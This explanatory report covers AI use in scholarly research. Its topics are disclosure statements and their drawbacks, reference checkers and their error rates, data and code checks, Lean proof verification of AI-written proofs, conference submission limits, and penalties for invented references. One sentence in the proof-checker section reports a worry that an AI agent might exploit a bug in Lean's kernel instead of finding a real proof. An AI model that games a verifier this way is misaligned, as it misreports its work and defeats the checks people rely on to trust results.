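Some authors also avoid disclosure because they fear biased editorial reviews, according to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site. Their fear has some basis. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust in those who disclose using AI, and Weaver and Seghers's team reports that disclosure can also reduce trust in scholarly work. These findings don't show how often reviewers reject a paper because of a disclosure. Measuring that would take an experiment with real or realistic manuscripts.

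Extra caution from readers might be reasonable if AI-assisted papers contain more errors, but it penalises only authors who disclose their use of AI. Suppose 770 of 1,000 biomedical papers are AI-assisted, the rate Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for 2025, and 57 disclose it, the higher of the two medical-journal rates. Of the 943 papers without a disclosure, 713 (76%) are also AI-assisted. A reader who trusts those 943 papers more is mostly favouring papers that used AI without disclosing it.

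Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use can deter authors if nobody checks. Suppose an author expects a 30% chance of acceptance without a disclosure and 27% with one, and expects the journal to reject the paper if it discovers undisclosed use. Not disclosing gives the better chance of publication unless the journal catches more than 10% of cases of undisclosed use. Editors rarely have firm evidence unless an author leaves in a chatbot's stock phrase, as in the undeclared cases that Glynn (2024) studied. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) urges journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and to publish regular reports, which would at least show authors whether journals were checking.

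### A weak statement and an adequate one

The hospital team could satisfy many journals with something like this:

> The authors used an AI chatbot while preparing this study. They checked its output and accept responsibility for the paper.

The same two sentences would fit a study in which a model fixed some commas and one in which it produced the main result. An adequate statement might read:

> In March 2026 we ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on our own server to decide which of 4,000 incident reports described a medication error. The prompt, settings and labels are in our data repository. Two nurses who had not seen the labels classified a random sample of 200 reports from shifts with naps and 200 from shifts without. Among reports without a medication error, the model wrongly flagged 7 of 140 from shifts with naps and 21 of 140 from shifts without. We corrected the results for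 this difference. We also used the model to polish the English in the Discussion, but not to suggest the hypothesis or choose the analysis.

Readers can see from the second statement that the model made three times as many false alarms for one group as for the other, enough to create the false benefit of naps in the earlier example. They also know which model to rerun. The sentence about polishing is the least useful part, and the team could leave it out if the journal doesn't require it.

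He and Bu disclosed their own use of models in detail. They named the models and said they helped classify journal policies, find disclosures in the full papers and sort journals by field. Readers can therefore see that a model helped produce the count of 76 papers. He and Bu also referred readers to the prompts and noted that models polished some of the language. They said people reviewed all the final outputs but didn't report how many mistakes the review found, so readers can't judge how reliable the models were.

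Some editors would object to certain uses of AI even if authors disclosed them. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship* reports a consensus among 53 editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain medicine journals, or their delegates, that original ideas should come only from humans. That would rule out work like Claude's invariant subspace paper. It is hard to see what readers would gain, since the proof is equally valid whether a person or a model thought of it. A ban would also give authors a strong reason to claim a model's ideas as their own.

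### Categories, checklists and logs

Several groups are trying to make disclosure statements more specific and easier to compare. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a draft published for consultation in July, would require authors to disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantially influences the research or its reporting. Authors would decide by asking whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how they did the research or assess its reliability.

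Under this test, the hospital team would have to disclose the labelling even if a nurse later checked every label, because the model made a decision that experts normally make. Spelling, grammar and polishing would be exempt. Many small uses could still add up to something worth disclosing, for example if the team repeatedly accepted a model's suggestions about what the results meant. The draft rejects a numerical threshold because there is no clear way to measure how much of a study a model influenced. Authors will therefore disagree about borderline cases.

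The draft also sorts AI use into 18 tasks, from idea generation to editing. STM, the publishers' association behind *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*, released its own classification in September 2025 and is now helping to develop the global standard. Fixed categories would let researchers count, for instance, how many papers used AI for data analysis, which nobody can do reliably from free-form statements. The organisers plan a final round of consultation for late 2026 and early 2027.

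Mehta, Felder and colleagues (2026), in *A call for clarity*, propose dividing AI use more simply into conceptual contributions, help with language and help with research. For each, they distinguish generally acceptable uses from those that raise integrity concerns. Their prototype online form turns an author's answers into a standard statement with a reference number that links to a public summary. The summary avoids journals' space limits, but it contains only what the author chose to enter.

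Other checklists ask for more technical detail. Enago's *Ensuring Transparency in Medical Research with the GAMER Statement* describes a nine-item checklist that asks authors to name the tool and its version, describe their prompting techniques and explain what the AI did. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Philippine ear, nose and throat journal PJOHNS, goes further by asking for the full prompt behind any research results and the date and time of the query, along with the tool and version. These details matter a lot when a model produced the data, but they are of little use to readers when it only corrected grammar.

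A complete log of a model's work contains more than any summary. When Anthropic published a mathematics paper by Claude in August 2026, it also released detailed transcripts of how the model reached the result. In its account of the work, Anthropic mentions "some encouraging prompts" from people, and outsiders can use the transcripts to judge how much those prompts contributed.

The hospital team couldn't publish its full logs because they would contain confidential incident reports. Weaver and colleagues are consulting on alternatives, such as sharing logs with readers or reviewers on request or keeping them only for investigations. The team could publish its prompt and the model's labels and keep the rest for an investigator. Authors can still leave sessions out of a log, but inventing a consistent record takes more effort than writing a vague sentence.

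### The case against routine disclosure

Hosseini and colleagues used to favour mandatory disclosure but now think it should be voluntary when a model only revises existing text. They argue that a general statement doesn't show which sentences the model changed, so it can't help readers evaluate particular claims, and that marking every affected sentence would be impractical. They add that authors don't credit spelling checkers, and that they knew of no journal that banned this kind of AI help, so editors don't need disclosure to enforce a ban. They also argue that because nobody can reliably detect the help, a disclosure requirement mostly affects honest authors.

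They also worry that a disclosure could reveal to reviewers that the author isn't a native English speaker. Holzwarth and colleagues' comparison of countries supports this concern. The share of AI-assisted papers was about twice as high in countries where most people aren't native English speakers, so any penalty for disclosing would fall more heavily on authors there. Hosseini and colleagues suggest optional checkboxes whose answers appear only after publication.

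But this argument covers little beyond polishing, which Hosseini and colleagues themselves distinguish from generating new text. *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure*, from SARUA, an association of southern African universities, points out that readers normally assume a paper's position comes from its authors. A different origin therefore needs stating. If a model proposed the hospital team's explanation for why naps help, that is worth a sentence even if the team rewrote every word. Reviewers also need to know whether a model labelled the data before they judge the paper, so that kind of disclosure can't wait until publication.

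A disclosure rule can be worthwhile even if it is hard to enforce. Journals require authors to declare payments from drug companies, although editors can't easily detect hidden ones. Weaver and colleagues are considering a similar rule for AI, under which authors with nothing to disclose would have to say so. Readers could then tell an author who denied substantial AI use from one who never thought about it. The drawbacks are more paperwork and the risk of making ordinary AI use look shameful.

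Exempting language editing from these disclosure requirements seems sensible. But authors who use a model only to reformat a reference list should still disclose it and check the list afterwards, because the model can change a title or invent a DOI. The draft standard is unclear on this point, since it exempts formatting but includes editing reference lists among its 18 tasks.

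## Which checks on AI-assisted work have been proposed, and how well do they work?

Disclosure depends on authors telling the truth about how they worked. Other proposed checks test the work itself by looking up its references, inspecting its data or rerunning its code. In mathematics, a computer can check an entire proof. Some conferences have also begun to test whether authors understand their own papers.

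### Looking up references

A reference checker splits each entry in the reference list into title, authors, journal, year and DOI, then searches for a matching record. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, which starts with a stored list of known papers because this takes the fewest resources to search. If that fails, it follows any DOI or link in the reference, queries eight scholarly databases, and finally searches the web.

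Requiring titles to match exactly would reject many genuine references, because authors drop subtitles and make typing errors. Fuzzy matching therefore accepts titles that are similar. Suppose a database contains "Short naps reduce medication errors among nurses on night shifts: a randomised trial", and the software divides the number of words two titles share by the number of different words in both. A genuine reference without the subtitle scores 10/13, or 77%. An invented reference with "doctors" in place of "nurses" scores 12/14, or 86%, so no cut-off would accept the genuine reference and reject the invented one.

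ICLR used a reference checker from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, on its 2026 submissions. The checker screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check, according to Naddaf and Quill. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. ICLR reports that the software often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper. At five minutes per reference, checking all 9,000 once would take 750 hours.

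ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed authors to appeal. Li and colleagues count 647 such rejections, or 3.3% of submissions. Roughly a third of the flagged manuscripts were therefore not rejected for their references, though authors may have withdrawn some of them first. If ICLR had automatically rejected every flagged manuscript, it could have rejected up to 350 on bad evidence.

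An early scan by GPTZero found invented references in 50 of 300 ICLR submissions, some of which had average review scores of 8 out of 10. That is one in six, five times the final rate, so the 300 were probably not typical, or the chairs applied a stricter standard. ACL, a language technology conference, found the problem even later, during final checks of papers it had already accepted for 2026. It rejected more than 100 of them after experts confirmed that some of their references didn't exist.

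### How often reference checkers are wrong

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a reference checker and a test for such tools. They counted a reference as faulty if any key detail was wrong, even if the paper existed. The table combines their figures for references collected from real manuscripts with those in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

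| Checker | Share of 467 faulty references caught | Share of 2,889 correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 100% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |

These false alarm rates don't carry over to other settings. If GPTZero had flagged 47% of the correct references at ICLR, people would have had over 300,000 to check instead of 9,000. GPTZero may have used a different version or a higher threshold there. In a second test, which used clean bibliographic records, GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 correct references. Messy formatting probably explains much of the difference, since software can misread a reference before searching for it. Databases can also hold different details from the publisher's page.

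CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 invented references from rejected conference papers. The organisers had already found all 957, so the result doesn't show how well CiteTracer would catch the ones they missed. The tool also puts unclear cases, such as blog posts and variant spellings of names, in a separate category, which seems better than labelling every reference real or fake.

Authors can run checks like these themselves. CiteAudit is free for up to 500 references a day, and Naddaf and Quill describe an open-source tool called CheckIfExist. Another, bibCheck, also flags retracted papers and is free to scientists at CNRS, the French national research agency. If errors are independent, even CiteAudit's 3.5% false alarm rate gives a paper with 50 correct references about an 83% chance of at least one false flag. An author therefore has good reason to recheck a flagged reference, but a flag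 is weak grounds for an editor to reject the paper. A clean result also doesn't show that the cited papers support the claims.

### Raw data and images

Reference checking works because public databases list most real papers. No such database exists for real measurements, so editors have to ask authors for evidence that they took the measurements they report. The simplest rule requires authors to deposit their raw data, with one row per participant instead of a table of averages. Others can then find calculation errors, duplicated rows and the odd patterns that digit tests look for.

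Data deposit would have exposed many of the false trials that editors at *Anaesthesia* found once they had patient-level data. It is less effective against a careful forger, as the Italian eye researchers showed when they improved their fake data. Honest teams with confidential records sometimes cannot deposit them, though an investigator could still read the records on the team's own computers.

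Raw instrument files are harder to fake than spreadsheets. A microscope may record its settings, the time and background noise along with the picture, and a forger has to make all of these consistent. A digital signature would make later changes detectable. The instrument would compute a short code from the file's contents and sign it with a secret key stored in the device, so if someone altered even one pixel, the code would no longer match. But a signature can't show that the sample was labelled correctly, and laboratories that can't afford new instruments couldn't provide signatures.

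Image-screening software compares a paper's figures with one another and with published images, so it can find a western blot that an author has reused, flipped or cropped. A blot newly generated by AI has no earlier copy, so the software has to classify the image as real or artificial, which the detectors described earlier did unreliably.

In studies that use open health datasets, the data are real and the usual problem is unreported tests. Registering each analysis before accessing the data would reveal how many tests a team planned. If a paper mill registers 100 comparisons and publishes five, readers can divide the usual 5% threshold by 100 and require a p-value below 0.0005, which few chance findings would meet. This works only if someone controls access to the data. Anyone can already download NHANES, for example, run all the tests and then register only the one that succeeded.

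### Code that runs, and spot checks

A journal can require code that regenerates every table on a clean computer. This catches miscopied numbers, missing files and results that the code never produced. AI agents have made such checks much less laborious when the authors supply working code and data, but the checks can't show that the data are true.

Repeating a study from the beginning tests much more, but it costs far too much to do for every paper. A group of journals could share the cost of repeating a random 5% of the papers they accept. An author with one paper would have a 5% chance of being checked, while a paper mill that places 100 papers would have a 99.4% chance of having at least one checked. For a clinical trial, the journals could start by asking the hospital whether the trial took place.

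A single failed repeat is weak evidence against an author, because a repeat study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will still miss it one time in five. Several failed repeats of the same group's work would be stronger evidence.

### Proof checkers

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, was introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. For instance, if a proof has established that a = b and b = c, the kernel accepts a = c. It applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

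On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture says that, apart from the negative even integers, every input at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

Mathematicians didn't have to read the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to know that it was correct. Lean's users certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled without errors and that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

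Proof checkers can have bugs too, and people using AI found several in Lean's kernel in 2026. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

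Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. A compiler bug could still cause an error, so Breitner also made a second version in another programming language.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

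People still have to decide whether the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a failed attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a statement that is true and easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it will pass every checker.

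For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already dealt with this problem. More than a year before the proof, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. The statement is two lines long, though it relies on other definitions in the library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

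Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Someone has to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm what it proves. Xena also reports that OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but readers who see a Lean file attached to a paper could easily assume that the file covers the main theorem.

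Hardware can be another obstacle. Checking Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took more memory than the reviewer's own machine had, so the company provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Ordinary papers need far less. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

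Empirical science has no equivalent, because its conclusions depend on observations as well as logic. The hospital team could write its whole statistical analysis in Lean and prove that the error rates follow from the incident reports. But the reports would be assumptions in the proof, so the kernel would accept the proof even if they were invented.

### Testing whether authors understand their papers

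Authors can now publish a correct proof that they don't understand. To discourage this, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the rules limit each author to five submissions and make the papers and their authors' names public. Because the papers are public, reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

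STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC lists 1,665. The limit didn't stop the growth, although there might have been more papers without it.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching each video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is a modest amount of work, but a recording is fairly easy to prepare for, since an author could memorise a model's explanation without being able to answer a question about it.

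Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) objects that judging papers by their videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen unconscious biases, and that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. STOC lets authors request exceptions, but someone without an experienced colleague may not know to ask.

Some other submission limits are stricter for newcomers. ICLR allows up to 20 submissions per author for 2027, but only one from people who have never published at a major AI conference. This should reduce the number of papers from people who have only just started generating them, but it also restricts honest researchers at universities with no history in the field, while barely affecting well-known laboratories.

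NeurIPS (2026) concluded that it couldn't rely on authors' declarations in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It decided to require authors to establish the provenance of submissions that show significant AI involvement. An honest author who kept no drafts or chat logs could have trouble doing so. The organisers also have to judge first which papers show such involvement, which again creates a risk of false accusations.

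### Checks that a fraudster can rehearse

Dishonest authors can run many of these checks before they submit. If an image detector catches half of all generated blots and its results are independent, a forger who makes ten and tests each one has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that it misses. Publishing the details of a detector makes evasion easier, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from measuring its errors and makes it harder for an accused author to respond.

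Letting authors try a check before they submit does less harm when they can pass it only by improving the work. An author who runs a reference checker will replace invented papers with real ones, though perhaps without reading them. To get a proof past Lean's kernel, an author has to fix its gaps. Random spot checks are hard to rehearse because authors don't know in advance which papers journals will choose.

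The costs of checks fall unevenly on honest authors. A rich university can pay for data storage, new instruments and staff to prepare code, while a small hospital may be unable to afford any of them. Journals could reduce the gap by providing storage, running the software themselves, and requesting extra evidence only when they have a specific doubt.

### Counting fewer papers

Another approach is to reduce the reward for producing many papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer scientists that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test understanding more thoroughly, for example with a blackboard talk where they can ask questions the candidate hasn't prepared for.

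A candidate would then gain little from a fourth paper, whether or not a model wrote it. If hospitals and medical schools did the same for promotions, paper mills might lose many of their customers, though some would still pay for three impressive papers. The cut-off date favours people who built up a long list of papers before July 2026 over those just starting out.

Fortnow also doubts that the usual evidence can show what a candidate contributed. Authors will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees use them to judge people, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. Judging fewer papers wouldn't remove the advantage of access to more expensive models, since a candidate could use one to produce all three papers.

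## Who is held responsible when AI-assisted work is wrong?

Under nearly all current rules, the human authors who sign a paper take responsibility for everything in it, including text, numbers and references that a language model generated. They therefore have to correct any mistakes. It is less clear who deserves punishment, because authors can share responsibility for a false statement without being equally at fault.

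### Three authors of one paper

Suppose one member of the hospital team asks a chatbot for ten references on night-shift fatigue and pastes them in without looking any of them up. Two of the papers don't exist. The common rule seems fair here, because this author chose the tool and could have checked its output in a few minutes.

A co-author who analysed the error counts did not know that anyone had used a chatbot. This person also signed the paper and should help to correct it. But the American misconduct rule depends on each person's state of mind, and someone who doesn't know about a risk can hardly be indifferent to it. arXiv is stricter and typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, according to CERN Courier (2026). It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to identify and sanction the person who posted the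 paper. This exception is practical, but it leaves an unsuspecting co-author of a small paper at greater risk than one in a large collaboration.

A third author wrote an accurate methods section and asked a model only to fix the English. The model changed "112 nurses" to "120 nurses", and the author missed it. This is the closest of the three cases to honest error, because the author expected only the wording to change. The excuse would be much weaker if the author had caught the model changing a number in an earlier draft.

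### When failure to check becomes reckless

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that anyone who uses a generative AI tool without checking its output is reckless. Under the American rule, recklessness requires indifference to a known risk, and they consider it well known that these tools invent facts and references. They compare such a researcher to a reckless driver who is indifferent to the danger to others. They acknowledge that only a few misconduct findings have depended on recklessness alone.

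The word "known" is the weak point, because a committee has to show what this particular author knew, and wide publicity doesn't prove that. Better evidence would be a training record, a warning the author had acknowledged, or a colleague's email pointing out an earlier false reference. Universities could make such cases simpler by warning every researcher in writing that models can invent references and change numbers.

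The risk of not checking references also depends on the tool. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve real papers before a model writes about them, and found that none was invented. Skipping the check is riskier with a chatbot that has no search function. The best chatbots now rarely invent references either, so an author could sincerely believe there was no need to check them. Recklessness may therefore become harder to prove as the tools improve.

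A faulty reference may come from a person or a platform rather than a language model. Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (2026) advises readers to consider such errors before assuming misconduct. For example, Tay notes that Google Scholar's "Cite" button sometimes gives slightly wrong details.

### References as data

Resnik and Hosseini now think an invented reference can be research misconduct, though they once thought none could be. They think it can be misconduct if the researcher used a generative AI tool that produced the reference, the reference served as data for the paper's findings, and the researcher showed indifference to the risk by not checking it.

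Most references give credit, provide background or justify a method, so they don't meet the second condition. References in a review article can meet it, because the review's findings come from the papers it covers. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of a drug's side effects in which five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, and none of the five exists. References can also meet the condition in a study of publishing trends, if its author counts include names from nonexistent papers.

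They base this on a US government definition of data as factual material necessary to validate research findings. They also cite a European definition, but it supports them less clearly because it explicitly excludes scientific publications. The argument is convincing for a systematic review, where the researcher records each paper's result in a table. Including an invented paper there adds an invented row of data, which is fabrication in the ordinary sense. The argument is less convincing for a looser review, where the same reference may be partly evidence and partly background.

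One objection is that this stretches a definition that officials wrote in 2000. Resnik and Hosseini concede that the drafters probably never thought of invented references, but say they are applying the existing reasoning to a new situation. Another objection is that universities would receive more allegations than they could handle. Resnik and Hosseini reply that only some invented references would count, and that they aren't asking universities to search old papers for them.

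The test has some odd results. An opinion article in which 12 of 14 references don't exist would probably not count as misconduct, while a systematic review with one invented study might. A reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim never counts, although it can distort a review just as badly. Leaving such references out is practical, because no university could investigate them all. Resnik and Hosseini cite an analysis that found inaccuracies in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications, about half of them major.

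### Retract, correct or do nothing

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract every paper that contains an invented reference. They argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check more carefully, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Resnik would base the decision to retract on the role the reference plays in supporting the results.

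Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit that found 2,810 biomedical papers with invented references, takes a similar view to Resnik. Topaz would retract a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be invented, but would usually correct a paper if it had only one or two and they didn't affect the findings. About 91% of the 2,810 papers had only one or two invented references. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would mean retracting about 2,800 papers, while a threshold of three invented references would mean retracting about 250.

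The milder view seems better, because retracting a large, sound trial over one false reference in its introduction takes good evidence away from doctors. An invented reference is still a good reason to check the rest of the paper before deciding whether to retract it.

Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026. They may not have known about most of these papers, so the figure is better evidence of poor detection than of leniency.

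Publishers respond differently when they find doubtful or invented references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns a manuscript to its authors if some references are doubtful, and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion are. PLOS doesn't automatically treat invented references as misconduct, because whether they are misconduct depends on intent and is for institutions to decide. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

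Publishers sometimes leave invented references uncorrected. Vainker (2026), in *The Committee on Publication Ethics*, reports three in a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) on the use of game elements in teaching. Vainker told the publisher, Wiley, in February 2026 and says that COPE accepted Wiley's decision to take no action. This is the complainant's own account. Judging by their titles, two of the invented works are meta-analyses and the third is about search tools, so they were probably not among the studies whose results the paper pooled. If so, they would not count as data under Resnik and Hosseini's test. But a short correction would at least save readers from searching for them.

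### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a much harsher penalty, a one-year ban for authors if arXiv has "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model generated for their paper. Such evidence includes invented references and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will accept only papers from these authors that have already passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

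The Next Web reports that arXiv gives no warning for a first offence, but a section chair has to confirm the violation and authors can appeal. If these appeals follow the ordinary procedure in arXiv's *Appealing a moderation decision*, a denial is final and comes without detailed reasons.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described slightly milder terms to CERN Courier. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Tay points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Authors shouldn't have to piece together the terms of such a heavy penalty from social media and interviews.

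Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This conclusion is fair when a results table still contains a model's placeholder numbers, but too strong when one reference out of 60 is false, since the authors may have checked the other 59 and all of the data.

Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that she welcomes the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. But a mill sells each paper under different customers' names, so a ban may do it little harm. Reese Richardson, who led the study of organised fraud described earlier, doubts that arXiv can handle the number of cases, and warns that authors will have little reason to change if it punishes only a few of them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions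 in September 2026. If one in 50 contained an invented reference, staff would have about 800 cases a month to judge, plus appeals.

Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited every author to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. arXiv can enforce it without proving that anyone did something wrong, but it restricts careful authors as much as careless ones.

ICLR punished invented references more mildly, by rejecting the paper rather than barring its authors from submitting for a year. Individual reviewers can impose penalties too. One who commented on Retraction Watch's article keeps a private blacklist of authors and journals. People on such a list have no way to appeal and may never learn they are on it. The same reviewer mentioned proposals to ban offenders from a journal or conference for five years.

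### Funders and governments

Funders have more power than most journals because they can involve official investigators. If NIH finds improper AI use in an application after awarding the grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, as Resnik and Hosseini note.

In February 2026, Retraction Watch listed a news report that China would punish universities that fail to penalize research misconduct. This could correct a weakness, since a university that investigates its own staff may prefer to avoid embarrassment, but it could also encourage universities to find someone to blame quickly.

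### Three papers with false references

In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor. *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (Retraction Watch, 8 September 2026) reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors for details and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers didn't resolve its concerns. The publisher needed to show only that it couldn't rely on the references, not that anyone had used a chatbot.

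*DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper on 13 November 2025 that criticised PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Five of the paper's 17 references don't appear to exist, and three others have wrong DOIs or links, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*. One reference credits Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, with a *Nature* article he never wrote. The journal hadn't updated the paper by 4 November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

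A scholar told the editors of *Disability Studies Quarterly* that an article in the journal cited a work the scholar never wrote. The editors checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. The article's history showed that the author had added all six after the first round of peer review, and the author confirmed using AI to generate extra references. The journal retracted the article. On 31 March 2026, its editor wrote to the six falsely cited scholars to apologise, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praised the editor's care and said she suspects that most invented references are never discovered.

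| Article | Faulty references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | At least 9 of 31 (29%) | Retracted about two months after the first news report |
| *DARU* | 8 of 17 (47%) | Not updated after almost a year |
| *Disability Studies Quarterly* | 6 of 117 (5%) | Retracted, with apologies to the scholars |

The paper with the largest share of faulty references is the only one that remains unchanged. Three cases that made the news can't show how fast journals usually act, but they show how inconsistent the results can be. Practice can vary even within one publisher. According to Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds ‘preposterous number’ of fake references in paper from Springer Nature* (2026), Springer Nature, which publishes *DARU*, has retracted the opinion article in which a hospital librarian found 12 nonexistent references.

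The last author of the *DARU* paper is also the journal's editor-in-chief. Editors shouldn't judge complaints about their own work, and the Taylor & Francis case shows that a publisher can act on a complaint itself. *Disability Studies Quarterly*'s editors had the best evidence of the three cases, because they looked at successive versions of the article and asked the author what had happened. That made retraction easier to justify than the share of false citations alone would have.

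### Who gets blamed in a team

A doctoral student might use a model to fill gaps in a reference list, while the supervisor skims the final draft and a third author never opens it. All three have failed to check the paper, but the student's failure is the easiest to prove because an investigator will find the prompts in a chat log. The supervisor was more likely than the student to recognise a false title, but the decision not to read the references leaves no record.

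Giving everyone the same penalty can still hurt junior researchers more than senior ones. A one-year arXiv ban could ruin a student's chances in the next round of job applications but barely affect a professor with 200 papers. Reese Richardson notes that in fields such as computer science, having a paper on arXiv can itself confer status. Zhao and colleagues' audit found more invented references in papers by small teams and less experienced last authors, so penalties would fall mostly on newcomers even if arXiv applied them evenly.

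Teams could reduce the problem by agreeing before submission who will look up every reference and who will compare the edited text with the original results. If a mistake gets through, an investigator can ask whoever was assigned the relevant check what they did, and the co-authors can show that they had reason to rely on it. If nobody was assigned the check, the project leader should take most of the blame.

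Senior authors can also come forward themselves. After GPTZero reported false references in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, one of its authors, Kyunghyun Cho, checked them with a colleague, posted a public explanation and notified the conference.

Resnik and Hosseini want penalties to reflect the nature, degree and frequency of the offence. On that basis, a student who lets one false reference through and promptly corrects it needs a warning and training. A supervisor whose group keeps letting false references through after a warning deserves a much heavier penalty, even if someone else typed the prompts.
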